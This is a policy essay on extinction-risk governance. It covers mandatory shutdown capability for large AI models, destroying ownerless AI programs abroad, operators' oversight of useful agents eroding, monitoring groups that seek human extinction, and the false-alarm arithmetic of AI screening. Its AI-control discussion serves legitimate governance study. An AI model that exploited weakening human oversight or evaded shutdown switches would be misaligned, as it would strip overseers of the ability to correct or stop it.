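In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it. The requirement would have covered only copies under the developer's control, so it would not have applied to an open-weight model that an entity ran on its own computers.

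If a program were on a computer abroad, the authorities would need that country's help. Schnader proposes letting any state destroy an ownerless, unregistered program by cyber means. This would avoid the delay of asking for help, but it would also let a state attack computers in another country on its own judgement. A mistake could shut down a hospital's systems or start a wider conflict. Requiring each country to act quickly on requests backed by evidence would be slower but safer.

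The people who are supposed to switch a system off may also stop paying attention. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, their operators check them less carefully and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. A legal duty to keep a shutdown switch would achieve little unless someone was responsible for knowing when to use it and had permission to do so even when the system was making money.

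### Watching groups that want everyone dead

An initiator who wants extinction is a poor target for threats and may not care what an attempt costs, so the best chance of stopping them is to find them early. Kallenborn and Ackerman propose that governments give someone in their intelligence or police services the specific task of understanding and identifying groups that want to end humanity or civilisation. Because such groups are rare, this could be a speciality for a few officers rather than a separate unit. They would watch three kinds of organisation:

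- terrorist groups that openly want extinction or collapse;
- factions with that aim inside terrorist groups that mostly want something else;
- groups with active apocalyptic beliefs that have not used violence.

They would also share what they learned with other governments, including hostile ones, since an attempt to kill everyone threatens every country.

All three categories consist of organisations, which made sense in 2023, when an attempt seemed to need a group. But they would miss a person who used AI agents instead of followers. Guy Bartkus posted in online forums but belonged to no organisation that an intelligence officer could have listed.

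Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that watching the third kind of group will be hard to reconcile with freedom of religion and speech, because its members have committed no terrorist act. Surveillance would also have practical problems. Nearly all the believers whom officers watched would be harmless, and those who felt persecuted might become less willing to report a dangerous member.

One approach is to monitor only groups that have already shown they are dangerous. A 1999 Japanese law lets the authorities inspect the premises of organisations that have committed indiscriminate mass murder, and demand lists of their members and assets. Japan has used it to monitor Aum's successors. This approach avoids judging any group's theology, but it would not have prevented the Tokyo attack, because the law applies only after a group has killed.

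Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to strengthen counterterrorism tools but also to increase the risks of surveillance. AI could look for dangerous individuals by reading what people write, but most of the people it flagged would probably be innocent, because so few people want to kill everyone. Suppose a company screens a billion users, 100 of whom sincerely want everyone dead. A tool that caught 99 of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would produce about a million false alarms, roughly 10,000 for each real case. The police could not investigate a million people, most of whom would have written a novel, a joke or a description of their own despair.

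The screening would be more defensible if it flagged plans instead of opinions, and if a person at the company reviewed each case before anyone told the police. Even so, a false alarm could bring armed officers to the home of someone who needed a doctor. People who feared this might stop discussing their dark thoughts with anyone, which could make the few dangerous people harder to find.

Governments might also use the threat as an excuse for abuses. In 1933, the Nazis used a fire at the German parliament to justify suspending civil liberties. Kallenborn and Ackerman recall that the United States justified torture and violations of civil liberties as ways to prevent another September 11. They ask what a state might feel entitled to do if it believed humanity's survival was at stake, and what a brutal state might do if it only pretended to believe this. They also describe how surveillance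 introduced out of real concern could later serve a dictator. An AI-run monitoring system would be especially useful to a head of state planning a coup, because it would need few officials who might refuse to use it.

Kallenborn and Ackerman still think that governments have a moral obligation to act against groups that want everyone dead. The two concerns are easier to reconcile if surveillance requires evidence of a crime or of preparations for one, a court's approval and an end date. Aum murdered the lawyer and his family more than five years before it attacked the subway, and the police did not need new powers over religion to investigate those murders. Under the same limits, police would have fewer grounds to investigate someone whose first crime was the attack itself.
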